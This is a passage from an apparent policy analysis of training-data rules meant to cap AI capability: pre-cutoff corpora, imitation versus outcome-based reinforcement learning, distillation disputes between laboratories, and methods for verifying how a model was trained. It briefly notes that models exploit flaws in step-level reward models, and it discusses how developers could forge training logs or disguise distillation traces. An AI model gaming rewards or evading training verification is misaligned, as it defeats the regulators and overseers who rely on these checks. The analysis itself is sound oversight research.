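A developer could avoid the worst sources. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) gives Pew's figures as 9.3% for .com pages and around 1% for .edu and .gov pages. But all these estimates depend on detectors that classify text by its style, and a detector accurate enough for a survey may still miss too much to certify a corpus. Suppose 35% of recent pages are AI-written, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly rejecting 1% of human pages. About 2.6%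 of the pages that pass would still be AI-written. If pages are of similar length, that is 26 billion tokens in every trillion, more than 80 times the text O'Brien and colleagues used to try to reteach a whole subject.

Better detectors would reduce this number but would not settle what counts as human writing. People and models edit each other's drafts, and the finished text doesn't record who did what. A website's assurance that people wrote its pages is only as reliable as its operators' knowledge of how the pages were written. Even a corpus written entirely by people can contain superhuman work, such as a chess columnist's account of computer analysis with moves that no human would have found.

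The simplest way to get a corpus nearly free of AI-written text is to use only text archived before late 2022. This selects text by date rather than by author, so it also excludes everything people have written since.

### Admitting only text from before a date

Historians and economists already have reasons to train models on old text. For example, a model trained on text about a financial crisis can't be used to test whether anyone could have forecast it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several earlier families of models with a training cutoff, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Developers have to train such models from scratch. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which is about a classical Chinese model, does not count a modern model fine-tuned on old books as having a cutoff.

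For *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. They knew of no larger model of this kind. To test how much such a model can learn from its prompt, they gave Python problems to talkie and to smaller models trained on text from the same period. Python is a programming language from the 1990s. The prompt included a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem.

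The models solved some of the problems, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, though one changed character is weak evidence. Performance improved slowly with model size, and all the models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, which includes code.

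The team also trained a modern twin of talkie with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language understanding and numeracy but worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from a different mix of subjects and from errors in scanned pages. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same texts transcribed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

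In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They compared it with other models on two sets of school science questions and a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing would score about 25% on each of the three.

| Model | Latest text | Weights | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday scenes |
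|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie is slightly better than GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and much worse than a recent model less than a third of its size. It is weak even on its own period. Its conversational version scored 22.6 on the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past. Kimi K3, a current model set to its highest reasoning effort, scored 94.4.

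These results do not separate the effect of the text's age from the effect of its amount. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think is enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15 trillion. A cutoff of 1930 would therefore limit ability largely by making text scarce, and developers can reuse the text they have, as Luo and colleagues did by going through theirs about two and a half times. A cutoff of 2022 would hardly limit ability, because it would leave most of the web available.

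A law can specify a cutoff date for training data more easily than a subject to exclude, but keeping later text out is difficult. An earlier version of talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the current one has learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Later text can get in through misdated documents or modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps and catalogue entries, and they say some later material probably remains.

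Modern influence also enters when developers turn a base model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's model, to judge talkie's answers in training, and an earlier version of talkie answered in listicles afterward. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this influence by accepting an example answer only if its words, apart from a short list of function words, came from a historical source.

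### Why a general ceiling is different

Removing a subject from the training data works, to the extent that it does, because fairly few documents contain the relevant facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering worked well for scientific knowledge, while other teams had less success filtering out toxic language. Toxicity is a tendency that doesn't depend on precise facts, so a model can pick it up from many kinds of text.

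General reasoning, like a tendency, seems hard to remove by restricting the training data. Talkie learned numeracy, and a slight ability to follow a new rule from examples, from text that contained no computer code. The filtered biology models could still reason about a passage on a subject they had not been trained on. A regulator could not remove reasoning from a corpus by deleting a particular set of documents, because almost any large collection of text contains people explaining, calculating and arguing. The evidence is limited, however, because every model in these experiments is far weaker than current leading ones. The experiments do not show how far reasoning would develop in a very large model trained only on old text.

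Lawmakers might instead try to limit the skill shown in the training data by allowing only work of ordinary quality. But the chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained on weak players' games outplayed those players. If the law also allows reinforcement learning, restricting human data may not limit ability at all, since Silver and colleagues' Go program became strong without any human games.

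Programming falls between a subject and a general ability. A model trained on a corpus with no code could barely program, so a cap on programming could in principle start by leaving code out of the training data. But developers would lose one of the most valuable uses of their models, and even in talkie's family, larger models were better at Python, using only the examples in the prompt.

Filtering a subject out of the training data is therefore a reasonable basis for a cap in a field that depends on specialised facts, such as a branch of biology. It works only while the model cannot look up the missing material and nobody trains it further on the subject. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can enforce both conditions, and a regulator could require it to, provided someone can establish which data went into the model. Once a company publishes the weights, it can no longer enforce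 either condition.

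## Where does imitation end and outcome-based training begin?

Rules on training methods need to distinguish imitating what people did from learning what worked. Training a model to predict the next word of a novel is imitation, and rewarding it for correct answers is outcome-based training. Expert iteration is harder to classify. In this method, a developer has a model attempt many problems, discards the attempts that fail, and trains the model to imitate the rest. This uses the same loss as ordinary text prediction, but an answer checker selects the text the model imitates. When attempts are graded only as pass or fail, it is also nearly the same calculation as reinforcement learning.

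### The two gradients

The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction of change in the weights that raises the quantity fastest. Take a single prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the model responds with attempt y. If a correct attempt earns 1 and any other earns 0, the average reward is the success rate p, which is the sum of π(y) over all correct attempts. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of p. Because ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) ÷ π(y),

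∇p = Σ ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y)

where the sums run over correct attempts only. Multiplying and dividing by p gives

∇p = p × Σ [π(y) ÷ p] ∇log π(y)

The fraction π(y) ÷ p is the probability of attempt y given that the attempt is correct, so the sum is the average of ∇log π(y) over correct attempts. Training a model to predict an example y has the loss −log π(y), so it moves the weights along ∇log π(y). Therefore

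reinforcement gradient = p × gradient of imitating the correct attempts

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. Reinforcement learning and imitation of the successes both add up ∇log π(y) for those two attempts. Reinforcement learning divides the sum by the eight attempts and imitation divides it by the two successes, so the reinforcement learning update points the same way but is a quarter of the size. Subtracting the group's average score, as GRPO does, hardly matters here, because it reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update.

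The factor p does matter when a model trains on many problems at once. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms differ only in how they weight problems by success rate, p. If imitating correct attempts gives every problem a weight of 1, plain reinforcement learning gives a weight of 0.02 to a problem the model solves 2% of the time and 0.5 to one it solves half the time. GRPO's weight is roughly √(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0.14 for the first problem and 1 for the second. Under all these methods, the ideal end point is a model that always answers every training question correctly.

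Imitation is not necessarily weaker than outcome-based training. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a one-line change that makes a reinforcement learning program divide by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. On mathematics problems, models trained this way needed up to 20 times less sampling to match models trained with GRPO, given a perfect checker. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the change gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves.

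Davis and Recht describe the reverse conversion, which carries out ordinary imitation as outcome-based training. The trainer samples from the model until it writes exactly the example's answer, counts only that answer as a success, and trains the model on it. Nobody would do this in practice, because it could take an enormous number of samples. But it means a lawyer cannot separate the two categories by the form of the equations.

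### Expert iteration

Expert iteration fits the rules' definitions of both imitation and outcome-based training. The training step only teaches the model to imitate a set of texts, but the procedure as a whole makes the model's own attempts more likely when their end result scores well.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, extend the argument to examples from any source, human or machine. Let μ(y) be the probability that the source produces y, and R(y) be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A model's average reward is the average of R(y) × π(y) ÷ μ(y) over examples from the source, provided that the source sometimes produces everything the model does. Since any positive number x is at least 1 + log x,

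average reward ≥ average of R(y) log π(y) + a constant

Fine-tuning on the successful examples maximises the first term on the right. Imitating selected data therefore raises a lower bound on the reward, even though the training program takes no reward as input. The bound loosens as the model diverges from the source.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the effect of a loose bound with two levers, a left one that wins half the time and a right one that always wins. If the source pulls each equally often, two-thirds of the winning pulls are on the right. A perfect imitator of the winning pulls therefore pulls right two-thirds of the time, which is better than the source but worse than always pulling right. If the developer collects new attempts from the imitator and repeats the process, the share rises to four-fifths, then eight-ninths, and after ten rounds to 99.9%. They get closer to the best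 policy without new attempts by reweighting the examples during training. A language model trained with their method on a fixed, curated set of examples scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students.

In practice, imitating successes has often worked less well than reinforcement learning. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that it tended to underperform, particularly in reasoning. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning collects new attempts after every small update, while expert iteration trains for a whole round on old ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that leaving out failures keeps a model closer to the source of its data, which limits its progress until the developer collects new attempts. But a developer can shorten the rounds. With one update per round, expert iteration becomes reinforcement learning with a different weight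 on each problem, so any number of updates that a statute used to separate the two would be arbitrary.

*CUA-Master* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer through both imitation and outcome-based training. Its developers collect action sequences that a checker has verified, fine-tune a model on them, and use the improved model to help collect more. Each round of fine-tuning restarts from the same base model, with the new sequences added to the old ones, so an inspector who looked only at the final round would see a base model learning to imitate a fixed file of examples. The developers then switch to outcome-based reinforcement learning to get past what they call a "capability plateau", so the two methods were not fully interchangeable, at least for them.

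### Distillation from a model trained on outcomes

A developer can avoid collecting successful attempts by imitating a model that has already learned from them. The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, rewarding it only for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-R1, the main model, went through a mixture of fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning, and imitation of its own selected outputs.

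DeepSeek then had R1 write 800,000 examples and fine-tuned smaller models on them, with no reinforcement learning. To test whether the small models could do as well by learning directly from results, it also trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Test | Reinforcement learning on the small model | Imitation of R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
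| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Easier competition mathematics | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| Programming problems | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The model trained by imitation scored higher on every test. An imitation-only rule that counted R1's outputs as ordinary text would permit that model and forbid the weaker one. DeepSeek also found that small models did better learning from a strong model's outputs than directly from human data, so the permitted model would probably also outperform one that imitated only human data, as the rule intends.

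The comparison does not isolate the effect of R1's reinforcement learning, because R1 is also far larger than its imitators, and some of their advantage may come from its size. The gap also varies between laboratories. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives average scores of 71.55 for DeepSeek's imitator and 58.45 for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but the scores in a similar comparison by the French company Mistral were much closer, at 60.71 and 58.91. Imitation also requires someone to train the model that the others copy. DeepSeek expects imitation to have limits, and says that going beyond human intelligence may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

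An ability learned through reinforcement learning can be copied with surprisingly little text. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight base model on R1's solutions to 920 past AIME problems. The fine-tuned model consistently outperformed three leading open models that other teams had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems. Some machine-written text may be unavoidable in a corpus taken from the web. A rule that allowed even a small amount could therefore let a model gain a good deal of ability if the text resembled R1's solutions.

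### Copying between laboratories

In 2026, distillation also became a dispute between companies and then between governments. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train other models to imitate R1, though an exchange is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic said that copying lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. It also called distillation a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

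OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In a letter to a US House of Representatives committee dated 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that Chinese developers had moved on from copying models' written reasoning and now combined machine-written data, large-scale cleaning and "reinforcement-style preference optimisation". Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the passage. If this is accurate, the copying already mixes imitation with reinforcement learning.

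In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and said DeepSeek had used it to train R1. China has rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article cites a South China Morning Post claim that Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, learned early on from the outputs of several models, including one of Moonshot's.

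The accusers have commercial or national interests at stake, and outsiders cannot easily check their figures. Even so, companies with strong reasons to stop others from copying their models believe they have failed to do so. If a country banned outcome-based reinforcement learning, its developers could obey the ban and still acquire much of the capability it was meant to prevent by imitating models from countries without a ban. They would not need secret access, since DeepSeek has published R1's weights.

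### Human work selected by its results

Training data that excludes machine-written text is still selected by outcomes, because people tend to keep what works. Mathematicians publish proofs that referees have accepted, and programmers share code that has passed its tests. Suppose that programmers' first drafts pass 30% of the time and that an archive keeps only the drafts that pass. A perfect imitator of the archive would write passing code every time. It would outperform the programmers' first drafts because it learned only from the ones that passed. The first round of expert iteration filters its training examples in the same way.

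Qin and Springenberg's inequality covers this case, since it applies whether people or models produced the examples. The selection helps more when a result is closely tied to the choices behind it. Every line of an accepted proof has to follow from earlier ones, at least in principle. But the winner of a long chess game may have played several bad moves, so keeping only winning games selects only weakly for good moves.

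Selecting among human-written examples still differs in practice from expert iteration. Selection can favour the best human work but cannot add an attempt that no person made, and it usually happens only once. In expert iteration, the improved model makes the next set of attempts, so the gains can build up, as they did with the levers. To repeat the process with people, a developer would have to wait for them to improve.

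A rule against training on selected human work would be hard to follow in any case. Publishers, editors and teachers discard work that fails, so most of what reaches a large corpus has passed some test. An unselected corpus would include abandoned drafts and broken programs in the proportions people produced them, but few people keep those.

### Preferences and approved steps

A ban on outcome-based reinforcement learning would normally leave preference training legal, and preference training does not have to involve reinforcement learning. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that a developer can fine-tune a model directly on the answers people preferred. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) investigates why training a reward model first and then using reinforcement learning often works better. Its best-supported explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing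 one, so the reward model is easy to learn and then narrows down the answers worth considering.

When a preference depends on correctness, the person stating it is checking answers. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and a mathematician compares two of its answers and picks a correct one whenever there is one. The chosen answer is right 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time, which is the model's pass@2. If the developer trains the model to imitate the chosen answers perfectly, its success rate rises to 36%, and three more rounds raise it to 59%, 83% and then 97%, without anyone rewarding a result.

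The judge in preference training does not have to be a person. To train R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek had another of its models compare pairs of answers, four times each, and kept 66,000 pairs whose scores clearly differed. These pairs did not involve reasoning problems, but a developer could use the same procedure on problems that have right answers. A statute that exempts preference training would have to specify whose preferences count and what they may be about.

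Another exemption might cover process rewards, where a person reads the model's reasoning and rewards each sound step, whether or not the final answer is right. These rewards appeal to anyone who wants to keep models near human ability, because a careful judge would not approve a step that no person could follow.

DeepSeek tried process rewards, which score a model's intermediate reasoning steps, while developing R1 and reported three difficulties. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether a step is correct, since people cannot label enough steps by hand and automatic labelling may not be good enough. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit flaws in any reward model that scores the steps. An inspector would also face the first two difficulties, because they would need to know what counted as a step and why it was rewarded.

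Rewards for individual steps can also depend on final results. A developer might run the model 100 times from each of two possible steps, check the final answers, and give a larger reward to the step that led to the right answer 75 times than to the one that led to it 25 times. Whether something counts as a step or a result can depend on how the developer divides up the work. For example, passing a test suite is the result of a programming exercise but one step in building a product.

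### Narrow and broad wordings

Suppose that lawmakers could write each rule in a narrow or a broad form:

- The narrow imitation-only rule allows developers to train only with the prediction loss.
- The broad imitation-only rule adds that people must have produced every example without help from a model.
- The narrow ban on outcome-based reinforcement learning forbids any training program that multiplies its updates by a score for the result of the model's attempt.
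- The broad ban forbids developers to let the results of attempts, by models or people, influence the weights by any route.

| Practice | Imitation-only, narrow | Imitation-only, broad | Outcome ban, narrow | Outcome ban, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Distillation from a model trained on outcomes | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
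| Imitating human proofs, code or games selected by result | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Fine-tuning on the model's preferred answers | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if the judges check correctness |
| Reinforcement learning from preferences | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if the judges check correctness |
| Reinforcement learning on approved steps | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if results affect approval |
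| Training several models and releasing the one with the best test scores | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

Both narrow wordings allow expert iteration and distillation, so a developer could comply and still get much of what reinforcement learning provides. The narrow outcome ban is the weaker of the two because it allows everything in the table, and it would mostly change which program developers use.

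The broad outcome ban closes these routes, but it also forbids ordinary quality control. A developer could not delete code from a human corpus because it fails to run, or correct a textbook's wrong answers after checking them. Read literally, the ban would also stop a developer from retraining a model because it had failed a safety test. An exemption for quality control would be hard to limit, since the program that removes broken code from a human archive can also pick out the successes among a million attempts by a model.

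The broad imitation-only rule is a more workable compromise because it lets developers select among human examples but not train on a model's attempts. However, following it would be expensive. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, says that collecting expert demonstrations by hand is costly and hard to scale. Developers therefore often build fine-tuning data from a stronger model's correct attempts or from the outputs of the model being trained, and the rule would forbid both.

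Lawmakers could fix the outcome ban in a similar way, by letting developers filter human work by its results but not letting them filter a model's work that way. Lawmakers would also have to ban imitating any model trained on outcomes. Either fix makes the legality of a training run depend on where its examples came from. An inspector could read the whole training program, confirm that it computes only the prediction loss, and still not know whether the developer had broken the rule.

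## Can the model or its training records show how it was trained?

The easiest way to find out where a model's training examples came from would be to examine the finished model, since training leaves traces in its weights and in the text it writes. Researchers have built tests for whether a developer trained a model on a particular text or on another model's outputs, and some of their findings suggest a test for reinforcement learning too. A regulator would need these tests to be accurate enough to justify accusing a company.

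### Testing for a particular text

A membership test estimates whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures the model's prediction error on the text, called the loss, which is usually lower after training on it. But almost any model has a low loss on a nursery rhyme, and a model may have a high loss on a dense contract even after training on it. Stronger tests correct for this by training many similar reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checking which group's losses on the text are closer to the tested model's.

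Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied one of the strongest tests of this kind to models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, using reference models trained on over 20 billion tokens of web text. They describe the weaker tests, which skip the reference models, as brittle, with a success rate close to arbitrary. An inspector who wanted to use the strong test on a leading model would have to train many models of about the same size, and nobody is likely to pay for that.

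According to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), under rigorous conditions the tests that are practical to run on large models do no better than random guessing at telling which texts a model saw in the first stage of training. Some earlier results looked better because the texts the model had seen were older than the comparison texts, so a test could score well by detecting a text's age.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives several reasons why it is hard to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. The model is trained on each text only a few times among trillions of tokens, so any trace of it is faint. The web is also full of near-copies, which makes it unclear what counts as being in the data. A news story that was not in the data may overlap heavily with one that was, and a lightly edited version of a training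 text no longer matches the original exactly.

An inspector enforcing a restricted-corpus rule could pool test results from many documents. Suppose a test for whether a paper was in the training data is right 52% of the time. It would flag about 5,200 of 10,000 virology papers if the developer had trained on them and about 4,800 if not. Chance would rarely move either number by more than 100. The inspector would need the model's token probabilities and a set of similar papers that were certainly not in the training data. Pooling would not help if the test were no better than guessing.

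*Beyond Data Privacy* reports that membership tests work much better on text used in fine-tuning. This is encouraging because developers would be most tempted to break an imitation-only rule during fine-tuning. But inspectors can only test for text they already have. They can download virology papers, but the correct solutions a model wrote during expert iteration may exist only on the developer's disks.

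### Traces of a teacher

Distillation may be easier to detect, because a model that learns from another model's outputs also picks up that model's habits of style. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) looked for these habits in grammatical patterns, such as how often a model follows a particular sequence of nouns, verbs and adjectives. The patterns identified the teacher from five candidates well more often than the 20% expected from guessing, though the paper says they leave considerable room for improvement. Measuring how similar the two models' answers were did not identify the teacher reliably.

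Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed this approach further in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. Their method, which needs only text from the models, profiles each candidate teacher by its recurring grammatical patterns and discards patterns that hardly differ between candidates. It then compares the suspect model's distance from each candidate with the candidates' distances from one another, and can return no match. In tests on publicly released models that developers had trained further after distillation, it consistently identified the source. The traces persisted through later preference training and reinforcement learning.

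Other methods require more access. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) uses the suspect model's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the suspect model with an earlier version of itself and reports near-perfect accuracy in identifying the teacher. It describes detection without the earlier version as "quite difficult" and leaves open what happens when a model has several teachers or goes through several rounds of distillation.

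These results would help a regulator catch a developer that copied a well-known model. But they all depend on a list of candidate teachers, which might not include a developer's own unreleased model. In expert iteration, the model learns from its own outputs, so there is no other model's style to find. A match would also identify only the teacher. Under some wordings of the rule, the inspector would still have to establish separately that the teacher had been through outcome-based reinforcement learning. A developer that broke the rule would also have a reason to disguise the traces. *Who Taught You That?* suggests that researchers could develop ways to counteract attribution to protect privacy.

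### A pattern in the weight changes

Reinforcement learning seems to change a model's weights in a distinctive way. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that it changes only 5% to 30% of the weights and leaves the rest effectively unchanged. This held for all ten language models and all seven training algorithms they studied. The changed weights were spread across nearly every part of the network. Runs with different data, random seeds or algorithms still changed many of the same weights, more than chance would explain.

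*The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Fine-tuning typically left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% unchanged. Judging by these figures, an inspector who treated more than 25% unchanged weights as a sign of reinforcement learning would make few mistakes.

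Later work suggests that this inspector would mostly be measuring the size of the training steps. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning produces changes throughout the network, but rounding erases most of them. Developers commonly store weights in the bfloat16 format, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, so a change of 0.000001 is about 80 times too small to register.

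The learning rate, a setting that scales every update, is the main influence on whether a change registers. In that paper's experiments, reinforcement learning became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, so developers use lower rates for it than for fine-tuning. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) summarises a related theory in which small steps and rounding combine with the structure that earlier training left in the weights.

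If small steps are the main reason reinforcement learning leaves weights unchanged, fine-tuning with an equally small learning rate would probably look like reinforcement learning and lead to a false accusation. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of unchanged weights gradually falls as reinforcement learning continues, so this evidence is weaker for long runs, which would probably concern a regulator most.

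The pattern also does not separate the training that a ban on outcome-based reinforcement learning would forbid from the training it would allow. Mukherjee and colleagues included direct preference optimisation among the algorithms they studied. It trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which the ban would normally allow. An inspector would also need the weights from before the suspected training, and would usually have only the developer's word that they were the right ones.

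### Different data, nearly the same update

Different training histories can lead to almost the same weights, a more basic problem that better tests would not remove. Each update averages the changes computed from the examples in a batch. Two examples that would move a weight by 2 and 4 units give an average change of 3, and so do two others that would move it by 1 and 5. A real batch affects a huge number of weights at once, so two different batches are unlikely to produce exactly the same update, but they can come close. Researchers call this forgeability. One dataset can forge another if it could have produced the same sequence of weights, up to a small error at each step.

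In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri used forgeability to test whether a model's owner could deny having trained on a particular image. For at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST (handwritten digits) and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10 (small photographs), they produced a training log that left the image out and still passed recomputation, even though the model had been trained on it. They conclude that an accuser could not "go-to-court" with the result of a membership test.

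The method failed for images that were unlike the rest of the data. The same may be true of text, so a developer might find it harder to deny training on a rare laboratory protocol than on one more solution to an algebra problem. The experiments used small image models, and each false log left out a single image, so it is still unknown whether a developer could hide training on a million examples, or a whole stage of reinforcement learning, in a large language model. Even so, the results show that neither the weights nor a log the developer produces afterwards proves how a model was trained. A verifier needs records that the developer could not adjust to fit the result.

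### Keeping a log that others can recompute

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed the basic form of such a record in *Proof-of-Learning*. The developer starts from random weights and logs the settings, the examples in each batch, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. A verifier chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the logged steps from the earlier checkpoint in each pair, and compares the result with the later one.

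The results rarely match exactly, because computer chips can add up the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. The verifier therefore accepts a small error. Suppose the log gives checkpoints W₁ and W₂, and the verifier's recomputation ends at Ŵ. A common measure is

error = distance from Ŵ to W₂ ÷ average of the distances from W₁ to Ŵ and from W₁ to W₂

If the weights moved ten units between the checkpoints and the recomputation ends a tenth of a unit from W₂, the error is about 1%. A strict tolerance will cause some honest developers' logs to be rejected, and a loose one makes it easier for false logs to pass.

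Jia and colleagues designed the scheme for disputes over who owns a model, and for companies that pay others to do part of their training. In both cases the cheat wants credit for work they did not do, so the scheme only has to make faking a log take at least as much work as real training. A developer hiding forbidden training has already done that work, and might be willing to do as much again to conceal it. Later researchers also found weaknesses in the original scheme.

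### Committing to the data before training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted the idea to a regulator's needs. They wanted a record that would expose a dishonest developer however much computing it was able to spend. Their scheme relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the file. The scheme has seven steps:

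1. The developer computes a hash of every training example.
2. It combines these hashes with a number of its own choosing to make a random seed, which determines both the initial weights and the order of the examples.
3. It trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
4. It gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
5. The verifier recomputes the seed from the data and confirms that the initial weights and the order follow from it.
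6. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of recent training on the examples listed just before it.
7. The verifier repeats the training on a few stretches that look suspicious, or on a random selection.

The second step guards against forgeability. Replacing one example changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the other examples. Choi and colleagues argue, but have not proved, that this makes it infeasible for a developer to train a model first and then find innocent data that would fit the same checkpoints. The step also rules out a run that secretly starts from an already trained model.

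The sixth step makes use of the fact that models briefly overfit to whatever they have just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

memorisation = average loss of W on held-out text − loss of W on d

This value tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then declines as the model forgets. In one test, GPT-2, with 124 million weights, was trained for 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000. On average, the value for each stretch of data was highest at the checkpoint that followed it. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to the largest examined, which had a billion weights, but appeared weaker near the end of training. A verifier can detect it with about 1% of the examples, and the new tests together use about 1.3% as much computing as the training run.

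Choi and colleagues could detect the false records they simulated, including the kinds that earlier researchers had used against proof-of-learning. Undeclared data was harder to find. The memorisation test cannot reveal it, because the verifier does not have the text to test. Repeating a stretch of training exposed additions as small as 5% of the data in that stretch, but only if the verifier chose a stretch that contained them, so the scheme can miss a modest amount of extra data added in a few places. Choi and colleagues describe the scheme as an opening proposal and list other kinds of cheating that it might not catch.

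The scheme does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model writes its training examples during the run and nobody can hash them beforehand. This is a serious drawback for a rule that bans only outcome-based reinforcement learning, because a verifier could not use the scheme to confirm that a developer's rewards came from people's preferences rather than an answer checker. It is less of a drawback for an imitation-only rule, since a compliant run contains no reinforcement learning to check.

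Expert iteration, however, fits the scheme fairly well. Choi and colleagues allow for a developer that receives several large datasets in succession and makes a new seed for each. If one of those datasets consisted of the model's own successful attempts, the developer could declare it truthfully, train on it exactly as stated and pass every check. To find the violation, the verifier would have to recognise from the examples that a model had written them, and detectors of AI-written text are not reliable enough to certify a corpus.

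### How many steps to check

Recomputing a whole run would cost the verifier as much as the run itself, so both schemes rely on samples. Suppose a fraction α of the training steps broke the rule, and the verifier recomputes k steps at random. If each check always recognises a forbidden step, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − α)^k

This is the pass@k formula, with forbidden steps in place of correct answers. For a run of a million steps:

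| Forbidden steps | Share of the run | Chance that 500 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 99.3% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 39% | About 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 4.9% | About 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 950,000 |

Sampling is therefore good at finding a long stage of forbidden training in the record. DeepSeek's experiment with reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-weight model took more than 10,000 steps, which would be over 1% of a million-step run. Distillation can take far fewer steps. One model in the previous section gained a great deal from R1's solutions to only 920 problems. With 32 solutions in each batch, a developer could go through all of them five times in 145 steps. In a million-step run, 500 random checks would have about a 7% chance of hitting at least one of those steps. In a run of 100,000 steps, the chance would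 be about 52%.

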